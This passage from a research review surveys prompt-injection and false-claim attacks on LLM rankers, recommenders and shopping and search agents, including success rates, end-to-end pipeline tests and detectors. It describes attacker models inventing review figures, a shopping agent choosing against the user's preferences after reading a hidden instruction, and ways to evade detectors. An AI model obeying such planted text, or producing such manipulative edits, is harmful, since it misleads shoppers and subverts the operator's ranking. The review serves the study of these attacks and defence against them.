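Kumar and Lakkaraju introduced a white-box attack of this kind in 2024. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack could produce unreadable text that still reliably raised a product's rank. Later methods are designed to produce more natural text. StealthRank (Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines the attack's aims into one quantity, called an energy, and lowers it by following the gradient with random noise added at each step. RAF (Xing and colleagues, 2025) chooses tokens in two stages, also guided by gradients.

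Jin and colleagues compared these methods on home and kitchen products. They used Llama 3.1 to produce the text and tested it on the four commercial models. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method did about as well as CORE's strings. StealthRank and RAF generally did better, but their success varied more between models. CORE's reasoning and review texts beat all three. The comparison may favour CORE, because its written arguments in the main experiment were refined using the answers of the model under attack, while the older methods' text had to transfer from Llama.

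### Model size, design and ranking format

Yin and colleagues repeated Qian and colleagues' experiment and extended it to more models. The table shows how often the redefining instruction, placed at the end of the altered passage, made the model prefer that passage. The setwise and listwise tests again used four passages. The rates leave out answers that the researchers couldn't interpret as a ranking.

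| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 75% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 3% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 8% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 92% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
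| GPT-4.1-mini | Not public | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 | 3% | 5% | No valid answers |

Larger models were generally easier to attack, probably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. But in pairwise ranking, the smallest Qwen3 model was far more vulnerable than the next two sizes, and the largest Gemma 3 model was less vulnerable than the middle one. In the web-page test, the larger Llama model also moved the altered page less than the smaller one did.

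The ranking format mattered mainly for smaller models. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the same instruction succeeded in 3% of pairwise comparisons and 71% of setwise ones. The instruction that replaces the task worked best in pairwise ranking. Its listwise results are less reliable because Yin and colleagues found a mistake in the wording that Qian and colleagues used. With the corrected wording, the attack's listwise success rate against GPT-4.1-mini was 40%, compared with 59% originally.

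Flan-T5 was the most resistant model that could still rank well. Its three-billion-parameter version reached an NDCG of 0.695 on one set of searches, the same as an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Flan-T5 has an encoder-decoder design, in which one network reads the whole prompt, with each word able to draw on those before and after it, and another writes the answer. The other models process the prompt strictly in order, and Yin and colleagues suggest that this gives instructions near the end too much influence. But they tested only one encoder-decoder family, so something about Flan-T5's training may explain its resistance instead.

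The instruction's position in the passage also affected the attack's success, although Qian and colleagues had thought it made little difference. With the largest Qwen3 model in pairwise ranking, moving the redefining instruction from the end of a passage to the beginning cut its success rate from 95% to 58%. Attacks also tended to work better on collections of shorter documents. If this holds for products, an instruction may work better in a short listing than on a long web page.

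Yin and colleagues then measured the effect on a complete ranking. A keyword search picked 100 passages for each query, and a language model reordered them. The researchers added an instruction to every irrelevant passage. Averaged across the models, NDCG fell from 0.658 to 0.295, below the 0.506 of the keyword search alone. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker would rarely know which passages were irrelevant or be able to edit them all. The result shows how much damage a widespread attack could do, but not how far one seller could raise one product.

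### Recommenders that read web pages

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, used longer texts and more recent models. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for recommendations such as the best vegan-pizza restaurants in a European capital. They saved the web pages each model's search found, about 14 per query on average. They then edited one saved page to promote a real business it mentioned, and gave the model that page and the unedited ones in their original order. None of the edits appeared on the live web.

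An attacking model had up to 20 attempts with each of 23 editing techniques to get the business into first place. Some techniques add claims, such as a "best of" list with the business at the top, and others add instructions to the model under attack. The added text can appear in the body of the page or in less visible places, such as image descriptions and metadata.

Caville and colleagues ran 124 trials on four queries, and the business reached first place in 62 of the trials. They also gave the models the unedited pages 160 times, and the business never came first. Because each search stopped at its first success, some of the wins may have been lucky, so they tried each of the 62 winning edits ten more times. The business came first in 94% of the repeats with Haiku but in only 58% with Sonnet.

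Claims worked much better than instructions. In the tests that covered all 23 techniques, claims in the body of the page succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions in the same position succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes recognised an instruction as an injection and named the page it came from, but neither model consistently identified false claims. This limits how much a filter for hidden commands can help, because a false "best of" list looks like an ordinary part of a travel guide.

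The attack on a wildlife-tour operator's page shows how the search adapts. The attacking model could change only the link titles and image descriptions, and it began by calling the company the highest-rated in the city. Sonnet gave the company an honourable mention but cited rivals' review scores. The attacking model then invented a review count for the company and claimed that it surpassed two named rivals, although one of them had more reviews. This moved the company to second place, with a note that it "markets itself as" top-rated. When the attacking model repeated the claim across many more links, the company dropped off the list. After nine attempts, the company came first and Sonnet presented the invented figures as fact.

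Sonnet was harder to manipulate than Haiku. With the full set of techniques, the attack succeeded in 12 of 46 trials on Sonnet and 28 of 46 on Haiku. Because the models had found different pages, Caville and colleagues also tested both on the same ones. For the vegan-pizza query, edits designed for Haiku put the restaurant first in 17.5% of tests on Sonnet, while edits designed for Sonnet worked every time on Haiku. The finding that more capable models are easier to attack may therefore not apply to newer models or subtler attacks, although the two models' settings also differed.

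Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary businesses. In six of the eight combinations of query and model, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, so a business would have to control the page or persuade someone to change it. The edits could also include false claims. Caville and colleagues didn't test whether truthful claims in the same style would work, so an honest business can't infer much from the success rates.

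The evidence on current models is also narrow. Sonnet 5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and none of them includes a 2026 model from OpenAI or Google.

### Shopping agents and agents with memory

A shopping agent can act on a manipulated ranking by adding products to a cart and paying for them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol secures such purchases with signed records, called mandates, of what the user wants, what is in the cart and what the user has agreed to pay. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and invented data to build a shopping agent that follows the protocol. They hid an instruction in one product's description and asked the agent for basketball shoes.

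The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of the ten without it. In six of the ten trials with the instruction, the choice clearly went against the user's stated preferences, such as a preferred brand. The signatures were valid every time because they prove only that nobody has changed the order since the user approved it. They don't show whether the agent had a good reason to choose the product. In the version that Debi and colleagues tested, the user still has to approve the cart and could reject the product. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, and the trials used only one shopping request, so they don't show how the agent would treat others.

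If an agent keeps a memory, reading an altered text once can affect later recommendations without changing any parameters, as in the DrunkAgent attack. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies how planted content spreads in a recommender where every user and every film has its own agent. When a user's agent considers a film, it and the film's agent both add a summary of the encounter to their memories, so text from one film's description can reach other users.

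In the main experiments, the attacker controlled a quarter of the agents of each kind and planted unusual ideas, such as an obscure theatrical genre. Hu and colleagues counted how many of the remaining agents picked them up. The number typically rose quickly and then levelled off. In one attack, the agents partly erased the planted text when they revised their memories. These tests measure how widely content spreads, not whether a target item gains exposure. They also let the attacker replace some agents' basic instructions, which a seller couldn't do.

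An attack on one user's memory is a test-time attack, because it changes only that user's input. A film agent's memory is harder to classify, since it combines contributions from many users' agents. The rule is that a test-time attack leaves unchanged whatever the system has pooled from its users, so an attack that spreads through these shared memories is closer to data poisoning, even though nobody has retrained the language model.

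### The altered item's guaranteed place

All the experiments with fixed lists put the altered text in front of the model. In a real shop or search engine, the text has to get there first, so the chance that a shopper sees the recommendation is

> chance that the text reaches the model × chance that the model recommends it once it has

An attack that succeeds 80% of the time when the model reads its text will affect only 1.6% of relevant searches if the product reaches the model in 2% of them. CORE's targets started last on their lists, but those lists contained only the ten products that Amazon's search had returned. A product that Amazon ranks 500th would have to reach the top ten before CORE's argument could have any effect.

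The two probabilities may also depend on each other, because the edit that persuades the final model changes the text that the retriever compares with the shopper's request. A paragraph full of relevant words might make the product easier to retrieve, while a meaningless string might make it harder. Caville and colleagues leave out retrieval so that they can attribute any change in the ranking to the edit. The next section covers a re-test of seven of these attacks in a complete pipeline, along with detectors for them.

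A fixed list also keeps the altered text's competitors the same. The winning claim for the wildlife tours ranked the company above two named rivals, but a live search might return a third that the claim doesn't mention. List length affects success rates too. A model choosing at random would pick the altered text 25% of the time from four passages and 10% of the time from ten products, so results from the two designs aren't directly comparable.

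## Tests of the whole recommendation pipeline

An end-to-end test does not guarantee the altered item a place on the list. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, ran such a test on seven attacks from the fixed-list studies. They put each altered product back into the search index and reran the search, so the product had to pass a retriever, a reranker and a generator before a shopper could see it.

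### Three stages and three indicators

Yin and colleagues drew 200 searches for each of two retrievers from Amazon's public product-search data, in which people have labelled products as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. BM25 matches keywords, while the dense retriever compares vectors computed from the search and each product's text. The retriever passed ten products to Qwen3, an eight-billion-parameter language model, which reordered them. The same model, given a different prompt, then acted as the generator and recommended three of the top five.

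For each search, the researchers altered the product that the reranker had placed tenth and, in a separate run, the one it had placed sixth. Without an attack, neither product reached the generator, so both started with no chance of being recommended. They tracked each altered product with three indicators:

- **Retrieval survival:** the product is still in the retriever's top ten.
- **Reranking exposure:** the reranker puts it in the top five.
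- **Generation success:** its title appears among the three recommendations.

Each indicator can be met only if the previous one is met, because the reranker can only reorder the ten products it receives and the generator receives only five. A frozen-context test measures only generation success.

### Results for products in tenth place

The seven attacks were an instruction that redefines relevance, CORE's review and reasoning texts, three gradient methods, and TAP, the branching search that Pfrommer and colleagues had adapted. The table averages results across the two retrievers. For the last column, the researchers manually put the altered product in tenth place, then ran the reranker and generator as usual.

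| Attack | Retrieved | In the top five | Recommended | Recommended, retrieval frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE, review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE, reasoning | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| StealthRank | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
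| Average | 79.9% | 29.0% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

About a fifth of the altered products dropped out at retrieval. The gradient methods almost never got a product recommended, while CORE's reasoning text succeeded more than half the time. With retrieval frozen, TAP looked like the strongest attack and CORE's review text did better than its reasoning text, but both orderings reversed in the full pipeline.

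The main difficulty for the attacks was getting a product into the top five. The generator then recommended 79% of the products that CORE's reasoning text had moved there and 94% of those that TAP had, compared with the 60% expected if it had picked three of the five at random.

The override instruction lost the most effectiveness. With BM25 as the retriever, 101 of the 200 altered products were still in the retriever's top ten, 31 reached the reranker's top five and 24 were recommended. When retrieval was frozen, 130 of the 200 reached the top five and 82 were recommended.

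Products dropping out of the search results explain only part of this fall. At the frozen test's rate of 65%, about 66 of the 101 retrieved products would have reached the top five, but only 31 did. The product's position in the reranker's prompt may account for some of the difference. The frozen test always puts the altered product last, where the reranker is easiest to influence, whereas in the full pipeline the retriever decides where the product appears. When Yin and colleagues moved the same products from tenth to sixth place in the prompt, the share that the override instruction got into the top three fell from 66% to 31%.

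The generator showed the opposite pattern, recommending altered products more often when they were nearer the start of its list. For example, when the researchers skipped the reranker, CORE's review text got 40% of products recommended from sixth place and 30% from tenth.

### Why an edit can help or hurt retrieval

Adding text to a listing can make it harder to find. For each search word, BM25 gives a product

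> rarity of the word × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length / average length))

where f is the number of times the word appears in the product's text. Common settings are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75. A word that appears once in a listing of average length scores 1, leaving rarity aside. If the seller adds an instruction that doubles the length without repeating the word, the score falls to 0.71. If the added text repeats the word three times, the score rises to 1.44.

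The same dilution affects a dense retriever, because unrelated sentences pull the product's vector away from the query's. But the dense retriever lost fewer products, keeping 68% of those with the override instruction, compared with 50.5% for BM25.

CORE's reasoning text benefits from repeating the shopper's search, which its template leads the attacking model to do several times. The dense retriever kept 98.5% of the products altered this way. On the 55 searches that both retrievers shared, it placed these products about 2.2 positions higher than BM25 did and put them in the top five about 20 percentage points more often. The choice of retriever made a consistent difference only for this attack.

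The repetition also means that the attacker wrote the text for one known search. A seller can guess popular searches, but shoppers word the same request in many ways. The experiment doesn't show how well text written for one search works on another.

### Success at one stage and failure at another

An attack designed for one stage may not work at the next. Yin and colleagues tested this by giving the same ten products separately to the reranker and the generator, with the altered product in tenth place. The override instruction put the product in the reranker's top three 66% of the time, but the generator recommended it only 11% of the time. TAP did better with the generator, at 78%, than with the reranker, at 58%. CORE's texts reached about 60% with the reranker and 30% with the generator. In the full pipeline, these texts led the reranker to move the product up to where the generator was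 more likely to choose it.

The gradient methods' strings had little effect even on the generator, the stage they were designed for. When the generator received the altered products directly, it recommended only 1% to 2% of them in tenth place and 4% to 7% in sixth. This suggests a more basic problem than the one the researchers describe. Their explanation, similar to their previous one, is that retrieval removed about a quarter of the altered products and the reranker demoted the rest because the attacks had been optimised for a generator.

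A difference in prompts is a likely cause. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of editing a product description, using fixed product lists and no retriever. They used the same three gradient methods to optimise strings on a Llama 3.1 model, then tested the strings on that model with a ranking prompt that hadn't been used in the optimisation. The strings moved a product up by only 0.1 to 0.3 places on a list of ten. TAP, which could query the model with the test prompt, moved a product up by 1.6 places.

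The measured gain depended heavily on the evaluation script. Nimase and colleagues scored the same StealthRank texts with two scripts, and the texts gained about 2.3 places with StealthRank's own script but only about half a place with the shared one. The scripts differed in prompt format, the wording of the request and how they handled product order, and the researchers didn't test which of these mattered. Either way, the poor results of gradient methods in the full pipeline probably reflect their sensitivity to prompts more than the protection that retrieval provides.

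### Does a fixed list always overstate an attack?

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated how well these attacks work. Unfreezing retrieval cut average success from 30.0% to 22.7% for products in tenth place, which supports their conclusion, but the average barely changed for products in sixth place, going from 32.9% to 33.1%.

The average for products starting in sixth place, just outside the top five, covers large differences between attacks. With live retrieval, the override instruction fell from 45% to 29% and TAP stayed at 56%, but the most dangerous attacks became stronger. CORE's review text rose from 58% to 66% and its reasoning text from 56% to 70%.

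Adding a reranker didn't always protect the shopper either. In another test with retrieval frozen, the researchers compared giving the generator ten products directly with reranking those ten and passing on only the top five. The attacks' average success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with the reranker, because it moved most of the altered products up. TAP's success rate fell by about six points, because the reranker often left its products in sixth place or below.

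The design also doesn't test whether an edit can move a product into the retriever's top ten, because every target was already there before the attack. An edit could only keep or lose that place. The results therefore don't show whether, for example, a seller whose product ranks 50th could get it into the top ten by repeating the shopper's words.

### Detecting the altered text

An operator could check each product's text before the language model reads it. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors, and none caught more than a few of the attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small model with 86 million parameters, did well on the override instruction and on Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings, and never flagged an unaltered product. But it caught almost none of the CORE or TAP texts, the ones that worked in the full pipeline.

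The researchers then trained Prompt Guard further on altered and unaltered versions of products from 104 searches. They measured the result by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are altered) with recall (the share of altered items that the guard flags):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained guard's F1 averaged 96.9% across the seven attacks when there were equal numbers of altered and clean products. The average fell to 81.2% when about one product in ten was altered, and about 29% of the products the guard flagged were clean.

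These two figures imply a recall of about 95%. In a batch of 1,000 products with 100 altered ones, the guard would catch about 95 of the altered products and wrongly flag about 39 others. As with RewriteDetection, false alarms would outnumber correct flags if altered listings were rarer. With a single altered product in the batch, there would be about 43 false alarms for each correct flag.

The guard wasn't tested on any unfamiliar kind of attack. Yin and colleagues kept the training and test searches separate, but both sets contained all seven attacks. The guard may have learned the style of particular templates. Both examples that the researchers gave CORE's attacking model, for instance, use headings that begin with "Understanding", "Explaining", "Detailing" and "Providing", and an attacker could easily write a different example.

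The researchers also did not test an attacker who adapts to the guard. This attacker could download Prompt Guard, train a similar copy and keep only the texts that pass it. The claim that these attacks are easy to detect therefore applies only to the seven attacks in their current form.

One test suggests that a change of style can help attack texts evade a detector that hasn't been trained on them. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system, and set the threshold so that it flagged 6% of the original descriptions. It caught 60% of TAP's texts when a Llama model had written them but only 22% when a Qwen model had, although both sets raised products by about the same amount. After the flagged texts were replaced with the originals, the Qwen set kept about three quarters of its gain.

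Combining this detector with a list of promotional words cut the remaining gain to just under half, but raised the share of original descriptions flagged to 10%. Checking perplexity caught only the gradient methods, because the other texts were easier to predict than the originals. The researchers didn't optimise any attack against the language-model detector, although StealthRank and TAP are designed to avoid promotional words. *SCI-Defense* (2026) proposes a detector for persuasive texts like CORE's.

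### How far one pipeline can be generalised

In Yin and colleagues' pipeline, one model served as both reranker and generator, and the attacks were designed against that model. This helps the attacker, who would normally face two unfamiliar models. The researchers chose the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 partly because it is known to be vulnerable. But in their earlier study of rankers, a similar override instruction worked far more often on the 14-billion-parameter version. So a larger model might recommend more than 15% of the products with the override instruction, though never more than the 59% that the retriever passed on.

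Jin and colleagues tested CORE on four commercial models, but only with fixed lists. *SCI-Defense* also used only fixed lists, with GPT-4o-mini, and reports that the last of ten products reached the top three in 16.5% of searches without an attack, 47.0% with the reasoning text and 66.7% with the review text. The review text also did better in the frozen test on Qwen3. It is unknown whether the reasoning text would again do better than the review text if a retriever chose the products that GPT-4o-mini ranked.

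The pipeline also used only titles and bullet points. A real shop can use ratings, sales and the seller's history, which are harder to fake than a description. Yin and colleagues expect these to weaken the attacks. A shop may also rewrite the search, personalise the results or check the final answer, but the effects of these steps are harder to predict. The test used a deliberately balanced set of products, in which a quarter of the tenth-place targets were irrelevant to the search, so its averages don't describe a typical catalogue.

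### A second pipeline, with honest edits

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a similar pipeline for web search and reached similar conclusions about retrieval. They collected 171,003 web pages and used BM25, a four-billion-parameter reranker and GPT-5-mini as the generator. They tested ten ways an honest publisher might rewrite a page, such as adding statistics or simplifying the language, and did not test attacks. The rewriting model was not given the user's search query.

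All ten methods made pages harder to find when they rewrote only the body. On average, the share of pages in the retriever's top 20 fell from 58% to 53%, and the share that the generator cited fell from 50% to 47%. The worst method, AutoGEO, cut these shares to 37% and 39%. It made pages much longer, which diluted the words that people search for. Other methods replaced those words. One rewrite changed "sleeping" to "somnolence", which few people would search for.

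Shopping was the only one of nine subjects in which every method reduced citations. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are already well organised for customers and that rewriting moves them away from the casual tone of shopping requests.

The type of retriever mattered more here than for most of the attacks on Amazon products. With a dense retriever, the share of AutoGEO's pages in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%. A dense retriever compares meanings, so extra length and unusual synonyms affect it less.

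Some of the losses in both studies come from how the researchers chose their targets. Kim and colleagues picked pages that had already reached the generator, so the share of target pages in the reranker's top ten started at 100% and could only fall. Even a harmless edit would push some pages out, because the pages near the cut-off were close together. Of the target pages, 5.8% fell from tenth place to eleventh and could no longer be cited.

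Publishers did better when they edited for all three stages. Rewriting only the title, headings and other structural fields raised the share of pages in the retriever's top 20 from 58% to 71%. A method that combined such edits with changes suited to the later stages reached 75% and increased citations from 50% to 58%. An attacker could presumably also design for the whole pipeline. Yin and colleagues tested attacks built for one stage at a time, so the success rates they found may underestimate how often a seller who knows how the pipeline works would succeed.

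### Search agents, conventional recommenders and live services

Studies of search agents, which run several searches before answering, usually begin after the agent has found the attacker's page. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, replaced the top one or three of ten real search results with attack pages and let the agent continue searching. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the attacker's product or service in 0% of cases, and those using Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. The rates for 11 other models fell in between.

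Averaged over the models, hidden instructions worked 0.3% of the time, while a set of fake sources that cited one another worked 37.2% of the time. This result, like Caville and colleagues' tests on saved pages, suggests that false evidence is a bigger danger than instructions. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can get the pages into the results, though three pages are harder to place than one.

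*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) likewise found that a single polluted page could lead language models to recommend products that don't exist, but only if the page was at the top of the results. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) followed ten agents through more steps, recording whether each one saw a false claim, adopted it, checked it, endorsed it and later corrected itself. Warning the agents in the prompt made them check more often, but checking rarely led them to drop a false claim they had already adopted.

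There is much less evidence on conventional recommenders, where candidate generation and ranking use no language model. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) shows that results depend heavily on how the two stages interact, so a test of the ranker alone could mislead here too, but the paper doesn't test attacks. The laboratory attacks on photos and histories mostly used a single model. Liu and Larson came closest to testing a whole pipeline. They tested altered photos on a two-stage recommender, but added the new item to the candidate list by hand.

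*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that small changes to item descriptions could promote obscure items or suppress popular ones in a recommender that retrieves items by their vectors. Despite the title, such an edit is a test-time attack if the operator doesn't retrain the model on it.

Live services run every stage of the pipeline, but outsiders can seldom observe the stages separately. Nestaas and colleagues' GitHub test is a partial exception. The attack failed seven times on Perplexity, each time in a trial where Perplexity hadn't read the page. This agrees with the laboratory finding that retrieval can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. No comparable count exists for an ordinary shopping search on a large marketplace.
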